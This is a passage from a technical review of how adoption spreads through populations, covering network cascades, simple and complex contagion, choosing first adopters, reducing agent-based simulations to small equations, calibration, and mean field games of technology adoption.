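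The objection is much weaker for small groups. A single group of 20 people with b = 2 and h = 0 takes 720 years on average to reach the halfway point, but among 1,000 such groups, all separate, one or two would reach it each year. If one technology were risk-dominant, it would gradually take over more of the groups, provided they stayed separate.

The calculation also assumes that people err independently. A prolonged network failure or a sudden ban could push a large share of a city off an app at once, and such a shock is no less likely in a bigger city. If a shock large enough to push adoption across the critical mass has a 1% chance each year, the average wait is 100 years whether the population is a thousand or a million. The distance to the critical mass still matters, because larger shocks are presumably rarer, but the long-run outcome now depends on how often shocks occur in each direction.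 For a large population, a history of outages and bans would therefore predict the chance of a switch better than the error rate of individual users.

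## Social networks and local influence

The models so far assume that people respond to the adoption share of the whole population, but most people see only what their friends, neighbours and colleagues do. Even in a city with 2% adoption, half of someone's friends may have adopted. Network models therefore link each person to a limited set of contacts, and a person's threshold becomes the share of those contacts who must adopt before they do.

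### Cascades from a single adopter

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) places Granovetter's thresholds on a network that links people at random. One person adopts spontaneously, others adopt once enough of their contacts have, and adoption is permanent.

While adopters are rare, almost nobody has more than one adopting contact, so the innovation can spread only through people whom a single contact can convert. Watts calls these people *vulnerable*. Someone with k contacts is vulnerable if their threshold is no higher than 1/k. A person with a threshold of 18% is vulnerable with five contacts (1/5 = 20%) but not with six (1/6 ≈ 17%).

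Let pₖ be the share of people with k contacts, z the average number of contacts, and F the distribution of thresholds, so that a person with k contacts is vulnerable with probability F(1/k). A random link from an adopter leads to a person with k contacts with probability k·pₖ/z, because people with more contacts are at the end of more links. If that person is vulnerable, they adopt and expose their other k − 1 contacts. Each exposed link therefore leads on average to

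Σ k(k − 1)·F(1/k)·pₖ / z

further exposed links. A single adopter can set off a large cascade only if this number is above 1. Watts reached the same condition by working out when the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that takes up a finite share of an infinite network.

The table applies the formula to a random network in which everyone has a threshold of 18%.

| Average number of contacts | People with five contacts or fewer | Further links exposed per link |
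|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.10 |

Large cascades can happen when people have between about 1.0 and 5.8 contacts on average. In sparser networks, one adopting contact can sway nearly anyone, but adoption cannot spread far because people live in small, disconnected clusters. Denser networks connect everyone, but most people have too many contacts for one adopter to sway them.

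When the average number of contacts is just below the upper limit for large cascades, almost every cascade stops at once, but a rare one reaches nearly everybody. Once the vulnerable people have adopted, the dense links give the others several adopting contacts each, so they adopt too. In simulations of 1,000 people with 6.14 contacts on average (the limit is slightly higher in a finite network), only one of 1,000 initial adopters set off a large cascade, so hundreds of failures would not have shown that the population was immune.

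Watts also found that large cascades are possible on more networks when thresholds vary more, and on fewer when the number of contacts varies more. People with low thresholds can be vulnerable even if they have many contacts, but people who are vulnerable because they have few contacts can't pass the innovation to many others.

### The critical mass on a network

A network can also have a response curve. Let q be the probability that the person at the end of a random link has adopted without any influence from the person at the near end. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* describes a way to calculate the size of a cascade by treating the network as a tree and following adoption from the outer branches inward. If a randomly chosen share s of people adopt at the start, the calculation gives

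q = s + (1 − s)·G(q)

where G(q) is the probability that the person at the end of the link has enough adopters among their other contacts. The slope of G at zero is the sum in Watts's condition, so the condition is the slope test from the first section applied to links instead of people.

The equation also applies to larger groups of initial adopters. With ten contacts on average and thresholds of 18%, a single adopter does not start a large cascade. But the equation has a fold at an initial fraction s of about 1.2%, and any larger random group brings in almost everyone. In a well-mixed population with the same thresholds, the initial group would have to be 18% of the population. Far fewer are enough in the network because some people happen to know two or three initial adopters, and when they adopt, others become more likely to know several adopters too. *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader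 Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks* notes that enough initiators can cause large cascades whatever the threshold.

Chance favours adoption here because nobody quits. In the simulations by Akhmetzhanov and colleagues, where people could leave, small neighbourhoods made participation collapse.

Local influence may also explain why people's thresholds differ in Granovetter's model. In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, everyone who might join needs the same share of their own contacts to join first. But they join at widely different levels of total participation, because some people's contacts join long before others'.

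### The one-half limit

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked when a convention can spread from a finite group through an infinite network if people always choose the better option given what their contacts do. He proved that it can't spread this way on any network if people adopt the convention only after more than half of their contacts have.

The proof uses the number of links between adopters and non-adopters. When someone adopts, this number loses their links to existing adopters and gains their links to non-adopters. If more than half of their contacts have already adopted, the number falls by at least one. It starts out finite when a finite group of initial adopters each has a limited number of contacts, so only a finite number of people can ever adopt.

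The limit is 1/2 on a line where people respond to their two neighbours, but it is lower in many other networks. On a square grid, it is 1/4 if people respond to their four nearest neighbours and 3/8 if they also respond to the four diagonal ones. In a hierarchy where everyone has three subordinates, it is 1/4.

In the earlier example of two document programs, people choose the better new program only if more than two-thirds of their contacts use it, so it can never spread by contagion from a finite group. The inferior old program needs only a third, so a few users could spread it along the line or across the eight-neighbour grid, though not across the four-neighbour grid. The risk-dominant option is the one that needs less than half of a person's contacts, so the option that errors favour in a well-mixed population is also the only one that can spread by contagion here.

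Close-knit groups can stop a convention from spreading. If every member of a group of new-program users has more than two-thirds of their contacts inside the group, none of them has a reason to switch back. Morris shows that two conventions can coexist indefinitely on the four-neighbour grid when the share of neighbours needed for a person to adopt a convention is between 1/4 and 3/4. In a well-mixed population, such a mixture would be an unstable fixed point.

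A convention may spread more easily if its first users are a random share of the population, however small, because some of them will be neighbours by chance. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that on the four-neighbour grid, any convention with an adoption threshold below half of a person's neighbours would then take over.

### Simple and complex contagion

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes *simple contagions*, which one source can pass on, from *complex contagions*, which need two or more sources. A cold is simple because one sick person can pass it on, even if that takes several meetings. Joining a risky protest is complex if people want to see several friends join first. A behaviour might be complex because it is worthwhile only when others take part, because people doubt a single source, because early adopters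 risk disapproval, or because excitement builds in a group.

The distinction matters for *long ties*, which link people who are otherwise far apart. A few long ties greatly speed up the spread of a disease or a piece of news. Suppose instead that people stand in a ring, respond to the two nearest people on each side, and adopt after two of these contacts have. A single long tie gives someone on the far side only one adopting contact, which isn't enough. A usable shortcut takes three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. Two of them convert one person. The third gives a neighbour of that person one adopting contact, and the newly converted person is the other. If the number of adopting contacts each person needs is *a*, the shortcut takes *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties.

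Replacing local ties with long ones can also break the chain around the ring. When each person has four contacts, every local tie is needed. With ten contacts, adjoining neighbourhoods have 15 ties between them and only three are needed, so some can be replaced without breaking the chain.

Centola and Macy simulated the same trade-off on a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each. When people needed only a few adopting contacts, replacing some ties at random sped up adoption, but replacing too many abruptly shifted the outcome from success in nearly every run to failure in nearly every run. When people needed more adopting contacts, replacing ties no longer helped.

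Many behaviours may lie between simple and complex. In a well-mixed model by Dodds (2017), in *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion*, people remember their last T encounters. Each encounter with an adopter leaves a "dose" of influence with probability p, and people adopt once their remembered doses reach a threshold. A tiny group of adopters grows if

p·T·P₁ > 1

where P₁ is the share of people for whom one dose is enough. With T = 10 and p = 0.5, this share must exceed 20%. Otherwise the behaviour needs a critical mass, if it can spread at all. If two doses are enough for more than twice as many people as one dose, adoption jumps as p passes the critical value instead of rising gradually from zero.

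### An experiment and an objection

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested these ideas in an online health community (1,528 participants, according to MIT News). Each person had a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" and received a message when one of them joined a health forum. Centola randomly assigned people either to a clustered network, where buddies tended to have other buddies in common, or to a random network with the same number of buddies per person.

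Over six trials, the forum reached an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks. People with more buddies in the forum were also more likely to return to it. The Future of Things reports return rates of about 15% with one buddy, over 30% with two and over 40% with three.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that clustering helped, but weaker evidence for a strict threshold of two, where people join only after at least two of their contacts have. Few people in a random network have two adopting contacts early on, so a strict threshold would have stopped the forum's spread almost immediately. Adoption there still reached 38%, so some people must have joined after hearing from only one buddy.

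Such exceptions can reverse the conclusion about long ties. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), Eckles and colleagues found that long ties speed up contagion when people sometimes adopt below their thresholds. They conclude that someone who wants to spread a behaviour should encourage long ties rather than introduce people who already share a friend.

A ring of 10,000 people with the same two-contact rule shows how this could happen. Adoption starting in one place advances by one person per step in each direction, so it takes about 5,000 steps to reach everyone. If the ring also has one long tie to the far side, and people with a single adopting contact join with probability 1% per step, the person at the far end of the tie joins after 100 steps on average. One of that person's four neighbours joins about 25 steps later. These two are enough for the two-contact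 rule to spread adoption from there, thousands of steps before the original wave would have arrived.

This result is compatible with Centola's experiment, which compared clustered networks with fully random ones in groups of little more than a hundred people, where shortcuts save little time. Eckles and colleagues mainly studied how replacing some local ties with random long ones changes the time a behaviour takes to spread. In a large population with plenty of local ties, a few long ones are likely to help if people occasionally adopt the behaviour early and then keep it up. If lone adopters soon give up, the advantage may disappear.

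### The speed of local diffusion

Local influence can also shorten the enormous waiting times in well-mixed populations, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 for risk-dominant conventions.

Suppose 1,000 people in a circle use the new document program, respond to one neighbour on each side, and each have a 1% chance of making a mistake each month. About once every ten months, two adjacent people switch to the old program by mistake, and the old program can then spread outward from them. In a well-mixed population, over 330 people would have to make the same mistake at once. A larger circle has proportionally more places for the change to start, so the time needed to convert most of the circle does not grow with the population.

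Peyton Young showed in 1998 that change is fast if everyone belongs to a small, close-knit group. Each group can switch by itself, so, as Morris notes, fast change doesn't require contagion from one neighbourhood to the next.

Gabriel Kreindler and Young (2014) found conditions under which an innovation spreads quickly through a network of any structure or size. If people follow the logit rule, make errors at least 5% of the time, and gain at least 150% more from the innovation than from the status quo, the innovation spreads widely in fewer than 80 revision periods on average. With a benefit this large and choices this noisy, the population no longer gets stuck at low adoption, much as the low-adoption state disappears past the tipping point in the tanh equation. Ellison's result is more useful for innovations with a modest advantage, but it depends on who influences whom.

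### Choosing the first adopters

A campaign may be able to choose its first adopters, for example by giving them free samples. David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos (2003) studied how to choose a fixed number of them to maximise the expected number of eventual adopters. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general. A *greedy* method, which repeatedly adds the person who raises the expected total most, achieves at least about 63% of the maximum, apart from a small error in estimating the totals.

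The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an extra initial adopter adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. Returns diminish if each adopter has one independent chance to convert each contact. They also diminish if influences from different contacts add up and each person's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The greedy method's 63% guarantee can fail when thresholds are fixed. If everyone needs two contacts who have already adopted, the first free sample may lead nobody else to adopt, while a second given to someone nearby sets off a cascade. The greedy method can't identify a good first choice if its value appears only after the second. No efficient method can guarantee a reasonable share of the best result for all networks with fixed thresholds, so the 63% guarantee is least reliable for behaviours with a critical mass.

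Well-connected people are not always the best choice for starting a large cascade. In Watts's random networks, if a share S of people belong to the large vulnerable cluster, a person with k contacts can reach it with probability 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ. When S is small, this is about kS, so someone with ten times as many contacts is about ten times as likely to start a large cascade. This advantage is large only if some people have far more contacts than average.

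Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, compared ten initial adopters scattered at random with ten from the same close-knit group. On networks made up of such groups, the close-knit ten started large cascades under a wider range of conditions. They sometimes succeeded even when people had on average ten times as many contacts as the best-connected vulnerable person, because members of a group could together convert people whom none could convert alone. A campaign could use this strategy knowing only who belongs to which group, without a full map of the network.

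### Moving influencers and long memories

The people promoting a new convention may also move between neighbourhoods. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates a committed minority of agents who always choose the same option, whatever the others do. At each step, a committed agent may swap places with a neighbour. The other agents don't initiate swaps, and they follow the majority of the choices they have seen around them in the current step and a fixed number of past steps.

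When the committed agents never moved, they had to make up 28% to 40% of the population for the new convention to reach half of it within 200 steps. When they had a 10% chance of moving at each step, the required share was 12% to 18%, depending on the network. Movement therefore cut the requirement to between a third and about half of its former level, a smaller reduction than the order of magnitude the paper attributes to even slight movement.

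Longer memories raised the requirement, because agents kept counting the old convention after their neighbours had abandoned it. Each extra step of memory mattered less than the one before. The total number of agents made almost no difference. When the committed agents could move, having more contacts made change harder, because each agent saw more people who still followed the old convention.

The required share also fell as the simulations ran longer, and most populations with moving committed agents eventually switched completely. In an equation fitted to over 350,000 runs, doubling the committed minority cut the time to full adoption by about 65%. A small minority in this model can therefore often convert the whole population if it has enough time. But the other agents never move or make errors, and the committed ones never tire, so the result may not carry over to a real campaign.

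### Approximating a network with equations

Simulating every person gives the most detail, but equations make it easier to see how the outcome depends on the network. The simplest correction to dx/dt = F(x) − x groups people by their number of contacts. Let xₖ be the adoption share among people with k contacts. The probability that a random link leads to an adopter is then

w = Σ k·pₖ·xₖ / z

If each of a person's k contacts has adopted independently with probability w, the number of adopters among them follows a binomial distribution. Averaging F over this distribution gives the share of people with k contacts who are willing to adopt, and xₖ moves toward that share. This method accounts for the influence of well-connected people but ignores clusters of adopters. Because contacts influence each other, an adopter's contacts are more likely than average to have adopted.

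The *pair approximation* also tracks how often the contacts of adopters and of non-adopters have adopted, so it can represent clustering among adopters. But it still assumes that the number of adopters among a person's contacts follows a binomial distribution for each type of person, which works badly with sharp thresholds. If people with ten contacts adopt once three of those contacts have, many non-adopters will have two adopting contacts and very few will have four or five. The binomial distribution overestimates how many have four or five.

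James Gleeson's *approximate master equations*, published in 2011, avoid this by tracking the whole distribution. Let sₖ,ₘ be the share of people with k contacts who haven't adopted but have m adopting contacts. People leave this group by adopting, or by moving to a neighbouring group when one of their contacts adopts or quits. The approximation comes in estimating how often those contacts change. For example, the non-adopting contacts of a non-adopter adopt at the average rate

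Σ pₖ(k − m)·F(m/k)·sₖ,ₘ / Σ pₖ(k − m)·sₖ,ₘ

where both sums run over all k and m. People with more non-adopting contacts count for more, because they are at the end of more of the relevant links. A matching set of equations tracks adopters.

The extra accuracy requires more equations:

| Approximation | Equations if nobody has more than 10 contacts | Equations if nobody has more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
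| By number of contacts | 11 | 101 |
| By pairs of neighbours | 31 | 301 |
| Approximate master equations | 132 | 10,302 |

Gleeson found that the master equations closely matched simulations on random networks, including cases where the pair approximation failed. If thresholds are sharp and nobody quits, the master equations reduce to two equations that give the same final adoption share as the tree calculation.

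All three approximations assume a very large network whose links are otherwise random. They leave out the chance events that can decide whether a small group of adopters survives, and they assume that a person's contacts don't know one another. In a clustered network like Centola's, two buddies who share a third buddy can both join because of that person, and even the master equations don't account for this.

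## Reducing a detailed simulation to a few equations

Gleeson could derive equations for a network because everyone in it follows the same simple rule. A simulation of solar panel adoption in a real city may have dozens of parameters and thousands of households with different incomes, roofs and acquaintances. Nobody can derive equations for it by hand. Yet the question is often about aggregate behavior, such as how large a subsidy must be before adoption sustains itself.

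Running the simulation at many subsidy levels is slow, and ordinary runs never settle at the critical mass because it is unstable. A small model of the adoption share would be quicker to analyse, provided it behaves like the simulation.

### When a small model is valid

There are two ways to predict the next adoption share. A modeller can run the detailed simulation for one step and then average over the agents, or average first and then run the small model for one step. The reduction is valid if both give the same result. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, writes this condition as

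PΦ = Φ̂P

where Φ is one step of the simulation, P is the averaging and Φ̂ is one step of the small model.

The condition can easily fail. Suppose 100 people stand in a ring and adopt once either neighbour has. Ten initial adopters become 12 after one step if they are adjacent, but 30 if they are evenly spaced. The adoption share x starts at 10% in both cases, so no equation for x alone can predict both results. A small model would also have to track something like the number of links between adopters and non-adopters, which is 2 in the first case and 20 in the second.

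*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) sets out a stricter condition for small models meant for choosing policies. Applying a policy in the simulation and then averaging must give the same result as averaging first and then applying the corresponding policy in the small model. In the ring, giving free samples to ten neighbours is a different policy from giving them to ten scattered people, even though both raise x by the same amount.

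Dyer and colleagues consider exact agreement between the small model and the detailed simulation unrealistic, so they minimise the average difference between them over the policies a government might consider. This requires training the small model on simulation runs that include those policies. In their tests, small models trained only on runs without a policy could give wrong predictions of a policy's effects and rank a worse policy above a better one.

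### Finding fixed points without an equation

Avitabile, Hoyle and Samaey (2014), in *Noise reduction in coarse bifurcation analysis of stochastic agent-based models*, studied a simulation of customers choosing between two products. Each customer gives a weight λ to the products' market shares and 1 − λ to a personal preference. If everyone has the same λ, sees the whole market and makes no errors, the market share follows a one-variable equation. When neither product is better on average, the slope test shows that an even split becomes unstable at

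λ = 1 / (1 + √(2/π)/s)

where s is the standard deviation of preferences. For s = 0.236, the value in their simulations, this is about 0.23. The simulations had 40,000 customers, who also varied in λ and made some errors. The market stayed evenly split when the average λ was 0.05, and one product took over when it was 0.5.

The formula no longer applies if the customers belong to two factions with opposite preferences. Avitabile and colleagues then used an *equation-free* method, which treats short bursts of simulation as if they were the missing equation:

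1. Choose values for the aggregates and create many detailed populations that match them.
2. Run each population for a short time.
3. Average the results to get the new aggregates.

A standard equation solver then adjusts the starting values until the output equals the input. This finds unstable fixed points as well as stable ones. Repeating the search while slowly changing a parameter traces how the fixed points move, merge and disappear. This method, called numerical bifurcation analysis, can locate a fold without an explicit formula for F.

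The main difficulty is noise. The solver needs the slope of the response, which it estimates by comparing runs from two nearby starting points. If random variation shifts each average by 0.001 and the starting points differ by 0.01, the estimated slope will be off by about 0.14, so a slope of 0.9 could be mistaken for 1.04. Avitabile and colleagues use the same random numbers in both sets of runs, so that most of the noise cancels.

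### Learning the equation from simulation runs

Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues (2023), in *Tasks Makyth Models*, used machine learning to find both the aggregate variable and its equation. They tested the method on a simulated financial market with 50,000 traders. Each trader has a mood between −1 and 1, which jumps when good or bad news arrives and otherwise drifts back to zero. Traders buy when their mood reaches 1 and sell when it reaches −1, and the mood then resets to zero. Other traders' purchases count as extra good news and their sales as bad news, with a strength g. When g is above roughly 45.5, the traders all rush to buy.

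The researchers ran 50 simulations at each of 11 values of g between 42 and 47. They described each state of the market with 39 numbers: 37 points on the distribution of moods, plus the rates of buying and selling. Using diffusion maps, an algorithm that looks for a low-dimensional surface on which the data lie, they found that a single variable was enough to describe the market near the tipping point. This variable rose or fell steadily with the average mood, so the average mood would have worked equally well.

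They then fitted a stochastic differential equation for this variable, z:

dz = μ(z, g)·dt + σ(z, g)·dW

The drift μ is the predictable part of the change, like F(x) − x in the adoption equation. The second term adds random fluctuations of size σ. Over a short time h, the equation implies a change with mean μh and variance σ²h. Two neural networks, one for μ and one for σ, learned the functions that made the simulated changes most likely.

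The fixed points are the values of z where μ is zero, and bifurcation analysis of μ gives the tipping point. The published version, *Task-oriented machine learning surrogates for tipping points of agent-based models* (2024), adds a second test on an epidemic among 10,000 people on a random network.

| Method | Tipping point in the market (g) | Tipping point in the epidemic (infection probability) |
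|---|---|---|
| Equation derived by hand | 41.90 | 0.166 |
| Equation-free method | 45.60 | 0.289 |
| Learned one-variable equation | 45.77 | 0.294 |

If the equation-free values are right, the hand-derived equation gives a value 8% too low for the market and 43% too low for the epidemic, while the learned equation is within 2% in both cases. The hand-derived epidemic equation is inaccurate because it assumes that each person's infection status is independent of their contacts'.

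The learned equations were much less accurate at predicting how long a population takes to escape from its stable state by chance. At g = 45.25, the market took an average of 434 time units to escape in the full simulation but only 84 in the learned equation. The epidemic took about 1,309 time units in the simulation and 348 in the equation.

Fabiani and colleagues point out that escape times change exponentially with the distance to the tipping point, so a small error in its location changes them a lot. But both learned tipping points lie slightly beyond the equation-free estimates, which should make escapes slower rather than faster. Overestimated random fluctuations would better explain the faster escapes, since escape times are also exponentially sensitive to noise.

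Simulating 10,000 escapes from the market's stable state took 18.6 days of computing with the full model and 34 minutes with the learned equation, about 800 times less. For the epidemic, the full model took 16 hours and the learned equation took one minute. These times exclude collecting data and training the networks. To compare escapes of similar length, the researchers also ran the learned equations a little further from the tipping point, for example at g = 43.75 in the market, which a user could not do without already knowing the right answer.

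The researchers also concentrated the training runs near a tipping point they had already located. With an unfamiliar simulation, the modeller would first need to search for the tipping point's approximate location, perhaps with the equation-free method.

### What each agent sees

Itkin proposes a way to judge in advance whether a single average can represent the whole population in simulations where a language model makes each agent's decisions. These simulations are expensive to run, so Itkin replaces each agent with a formula that has two to twelve parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the language model's answers. Whether the average is enough then depends mainly on what each agent perceives.

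| What each agent sees | Error of a model that tracks one average | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same aggregate as everyone else | Falls as 1/√N | None needed |
| A signal shared within its community | Levels off, at a height that depends on the number of communities | Track each community |
| Its neighbours | Depends on the network and may grow with N | Track pairs of neighbours |
| A private, distorted version of the aggregate | Levels off if the response is curved | Average over the distortions |

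If everyone sees the same number, the small model can apply the response curve to that number, and only chance variation between agents remains. If communities see different numbers, adding people to each community doesn't reduce the error this causes. Suppose the number seen in each of 16 equal communities is off by about 10 percentage points, independently of the others, and the response curve has a slope of 0.4. Each community's response is then off by about 4 points and the overall average by about 4/√16, or 1 point, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

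When agents respond to their neighbours, the equations must track at least pairs of agents, as the pair approximation for networks does. For example, in Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, a party invitation reached 13 of them by word of mouth. With Itkin's substitute agents, the invitation reached about 11 on a plausible network of acquaintances, but all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. Itkin did not have the real network, so the exact number reached depends on the one assumed.

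If agents respond to their past experience as well as the current signal, the small model also has to represent that experience.

### Why private errors may not cancel

Private distortions can lower adoption even if people are as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. Suppose the app from the first section is at its stable share of 80%, with m = 0.4. Half the residents think that 70% of the city has it, and the other half think 90%, so their beliefs are right on average. But F(0.7) is 75.4% and F(0.9) is 83.5%, so only 79.4% are willing to use it. The response curve bends downward here, so overestimates add fewer users than underestimates remove.

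For small distortions with standard deviation σ, this bias is approximately

½·F″(x)·σ²

where F″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The bias does not depend on the number of people. The chance error from their differing perceptions does, and is about |F′(x)|·σ/√N, where F′ is the slope. The two are equal in size at a population of

N\* = 4·F′(x)² / (F″(x)²·σ²)

Adding people makes the small model more accurate until the population reaches N\*, above which the bias dominates and the error levels off. In the app example, F′ is 0.4, F″ is −1.1 and σ is 0.1, so N\* is about 53 and the error levels off at 0.55 percentage points. These estimates include only randomness in what people perceive. If each person also makes a yes-or-no choice, the chance error is much larger and the total error doesn't level off until the population reaches roughly 5,400.

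Itkin tested the formula using EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a language model decides each month whether each household works and how much it consumes. The response curves came from DeepSeek's answers. The consumption response was almost straight, with N\* of about 25,000, and its error kept falling as the population grew. The work response was strongly curved, with N\* of about 29, and its error stayed at 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, in populations from 100 to 3,200. An estimate taken directly from the simulations put the levelling-off point at about 140, so the formula is only a rough guide to the population size at which the error stops falling.

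Itkin had predicted that private distortions would average out. All five predictions held for consumption, but two of the five failed for work. The explanation based on curvature came after these results, and it then matched the size of the remaining error without further fitting. The main predictions about shared and community signals also held for 12 of 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies. The curvature varied from model to model, and N\* varied with it.

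The later effect of a small error in each step depends on whether the small model shrinks or amplifies differences. Itkin shows that if the model multiplies differences by a factor L < 1 each step, an error of ε per step adds up to at most ε/(1 − L). Near the app's high fixed point, L is about 0.4, so an error of 0.55 points per step adds up to at most 0.92 points. Near the app's critical mass, where the slope is 1.6, errors grow by 60% per step. The model can therefore be accurate about the long-run adoption share but unreliable about whether a borderline launch will succeed.

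### Calibrating a simulation to real adoption

A small model can match a simulation perfectly and still be wrong about the world if the simulation is wrong. Calibrating the simulation means finding parameter values that make its output agree with observed data. According to *Large Population Models* (2025), the probability of the data under given parameters is typically too hard to calculate for agent-based models. Modellers instead run the simulation with many parameter values and keep those whose output resembles the data. INET Oxford's *Agent based model calibration using machine learning surrogates* describes using a fast learned model to filter the parameter values before running the simulation.

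Modellers also have to choose the decision rule. Langrené and colleagues list several kinds, including simple imitation, progress through stages such as awareness and information seeking, and psychological models of attitudes and intentions. Different rules can fit the same history but predict different futures. For example, contact and threshold rules both fit the Bass curve, but if a lockdown halved the number of contacts, adoption would slow under the contact rule and not under the threshold rule, as long as people learned the adoption share from the news.

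More detailed data help to distinguish between the rules. *Determinants of Spatio-Temporal Patterns of Energy Technology Adoption* compares four versions of a simulation of solar panel adoption in Austin, Texas, using household data from 2004 to 2013. It tests how well each version matches when and where households adopted panels, and which kinds of household adopted them. Even a version focused only on the finances performed well in some respects, so a good fit to one pattern would be weak evidence that neighbours influence each other.

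A single aggregate can sometimes rule out a mechanism. EconAgent reports a correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation, and Itkin tried three mechanisms that might produce it. Making people work more when prices rise could lower the correlation to −0.80. Changing how consumption responds to the economy could not lower it below about −0.43, and making work depend on employment gave the wrong sign. Only the first of these could therefore explain the published figure. If that figure had been weak enough for the first two mechanisms to reach, distinguishing between them would have required a second aggregate.

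Other aggregates provide no information about how the agents behave. EconAgent also reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. Itkin replaced the agents with coin flips and got a correlation of −1.00. Output in the simulation is almost exactly a linear function of the number of people working, so any agents would produce the law.

Cumulative adoption curves have the same problem. Suppose a simulation has no decision rule and gives the product to the same number of randomly chosen people each year. Over ten years, its cumulative total, recorded yearly, has a correlation of 0.99 with the Bass curve for p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, because both keep rising. A modeller who reports a correlation that high should check what correlation random adoption would give. New adoptions per year are a harder test, since they rise and fall in the Bass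 model but stay constant in the random one.

A good fit to the level of adoption may also be weak evidence that a model has the right tipping point. *The Use of Surrogate Models* analyses three models, including a simulation of the Philippine tuna fishery, and finds that the parameters that affect quantities differ from those that affect the type of behaviour. Data from a period when adoption was stable could therefore determine the first group of parameters but leave the second uncertain.

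Some recent simulation papers make modest claims. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) reproduces four familiar features of technology adoption among firms, including a slow start and a sudden takeoff, but presents this as a check that the model works as intended, not as a prediction. *Agent-Based Modeling of Low-Emission Fertilizer Adoption for Dairy Farm Decarbonisation* (2026) uses data from real farms and finds that the period of fastest adoption comes earlier with subsidies, but calls its results exploratory.

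Modellers can make the tests stricter by calibrating the simulation before they compare rules. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) sets up a baseline simulation and fixes its settings before trying any candidate rule, so nobody can tune the settings to favour one. The baseline must also leave room for the outcome to rise or fall.

Another safeguard is to predict data not used in the fitting. Lakkaraju, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven agent-based modeling, with application to rooftop solar adoption*, learned individual behaviour from San Diego data and tested the simulation on a later, held-back sequence of adoptions. This is a much better test than matching the original history, but it is most informative about a future in which prices and policies keep changing as they did before. A subsidy far outside the range in the data could still push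 the population past a fold that it did not reach in either period.

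## Forward-looking adopters and mean field games

In the models so far, people respond to how many others participate now or have participated before. This assumption suits an app that anyone can install and delete at no cost. But someone who pays once for a technology and keeps it for years also cares how many people will use it later.

Suppose setting up a payment app takes $20 worth of money and trouble. Once set up, the app is worth z(1 + 5x) dollars a year, where x is the adoption share and z, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much use the person has for it. Future benefits lose 8% of their value for each year of delay, 6% because of interest and 2% because the person may stop needing the app. The table shows the best choice for someone with z = 0.5.

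| Share now | Share later | Value of adopting now, before the $20 cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stays at 20% | $12.50 | Don't adopt |
| 20% | 60% after five years | $20.88 | Wait five years |
| 60% | 20% after two years | $14.35 | Don't adopt |
| 60% | Stays at 60% | $25.00 | Adopt now |

The same current share can lead to different choices, so it no longer determines the next step. In the second row, the person would gain $0.88 by adopting now, but waiting until others have joined is worth $3.35 in today's money.

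The difficulty is that people decide based on the future share they expect, but that share depends on what everyone decides.

### Two linked problems

A mean field game models many forward-looking agents who each optimise against the population's future path and together produce that path. According to Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, two groups founded the theory independently: Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé. They simplified the problem by letting each agent treat the path as given, since no individual noticeably changes it in a very large population.

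The model then works backward from a given path for the adoption share to find each person's best decisions, because the value of having the app today depends on its value tomorrow. It also works forward from today's population to find the adoption share that everyone's decisions produce. An equilibrium is a path that people's decisions bring about if they expect it. It is a fixed point, like those of the response curve, but it is a whole path rather than a single share.

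Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2018), in *Mean field limit of a continuous time finite state game*, suggest using such a model for people who switch between social networks or mobile phone companies. They prove that the game approaches the linked equations as the number of players grows, and that these equations have a single solution under a monotonicity condition. In the original theory, this condition means that players do worse when they are in the same state as others, as with strategic substitutes, whereas with strategic complements there can be several solutions.

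### The adoption threshold

*Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) models the adoption of a payment app as a mean field game. An adopter gains z(a + kx) a year, where a is the app's value without other users and k is the strength of the complementarity. Each person's z moves randomly between 0 and 1 over time. For example, it might change when someone starts splitting bills with a new flatmate. Adoption has a one-time cost c. People leave the population at rate ν, and newcomers without the app replace them.

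Let D be how much better off a person is with the app than without it, before paying the cost. While it is best to wait,

ρD = z(a + kx) + ½σ²·∂²D/∂z² + ∂D/∂t

Here ρ is the interest rate plus ν, and σ measures how volatile z is. The left side is the yearly return required on an asset worth D. The right side is the current benefit plus the expected change in D. A person adopts when D reaches c, which happens when z rises to an adoption threshold z̄(t). Unlike Granovetter's thresholds, z̄(t) is a level of personal benefit. It also changes over time and is lower when people expect more future users.

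The forward equation follows m, the density of people at each z who don't have the app. Below the threshold,

∂m/∂t = ν(1 − m) + ½σ²·∂²m/∂z²

The first term describes newcomers replacing people who leave, and the second describes people spreading out as their z changes. Anyone who reaches z̄(t) adopts and is no longer counted in m, so the adoption share is 1 minus the total of m.

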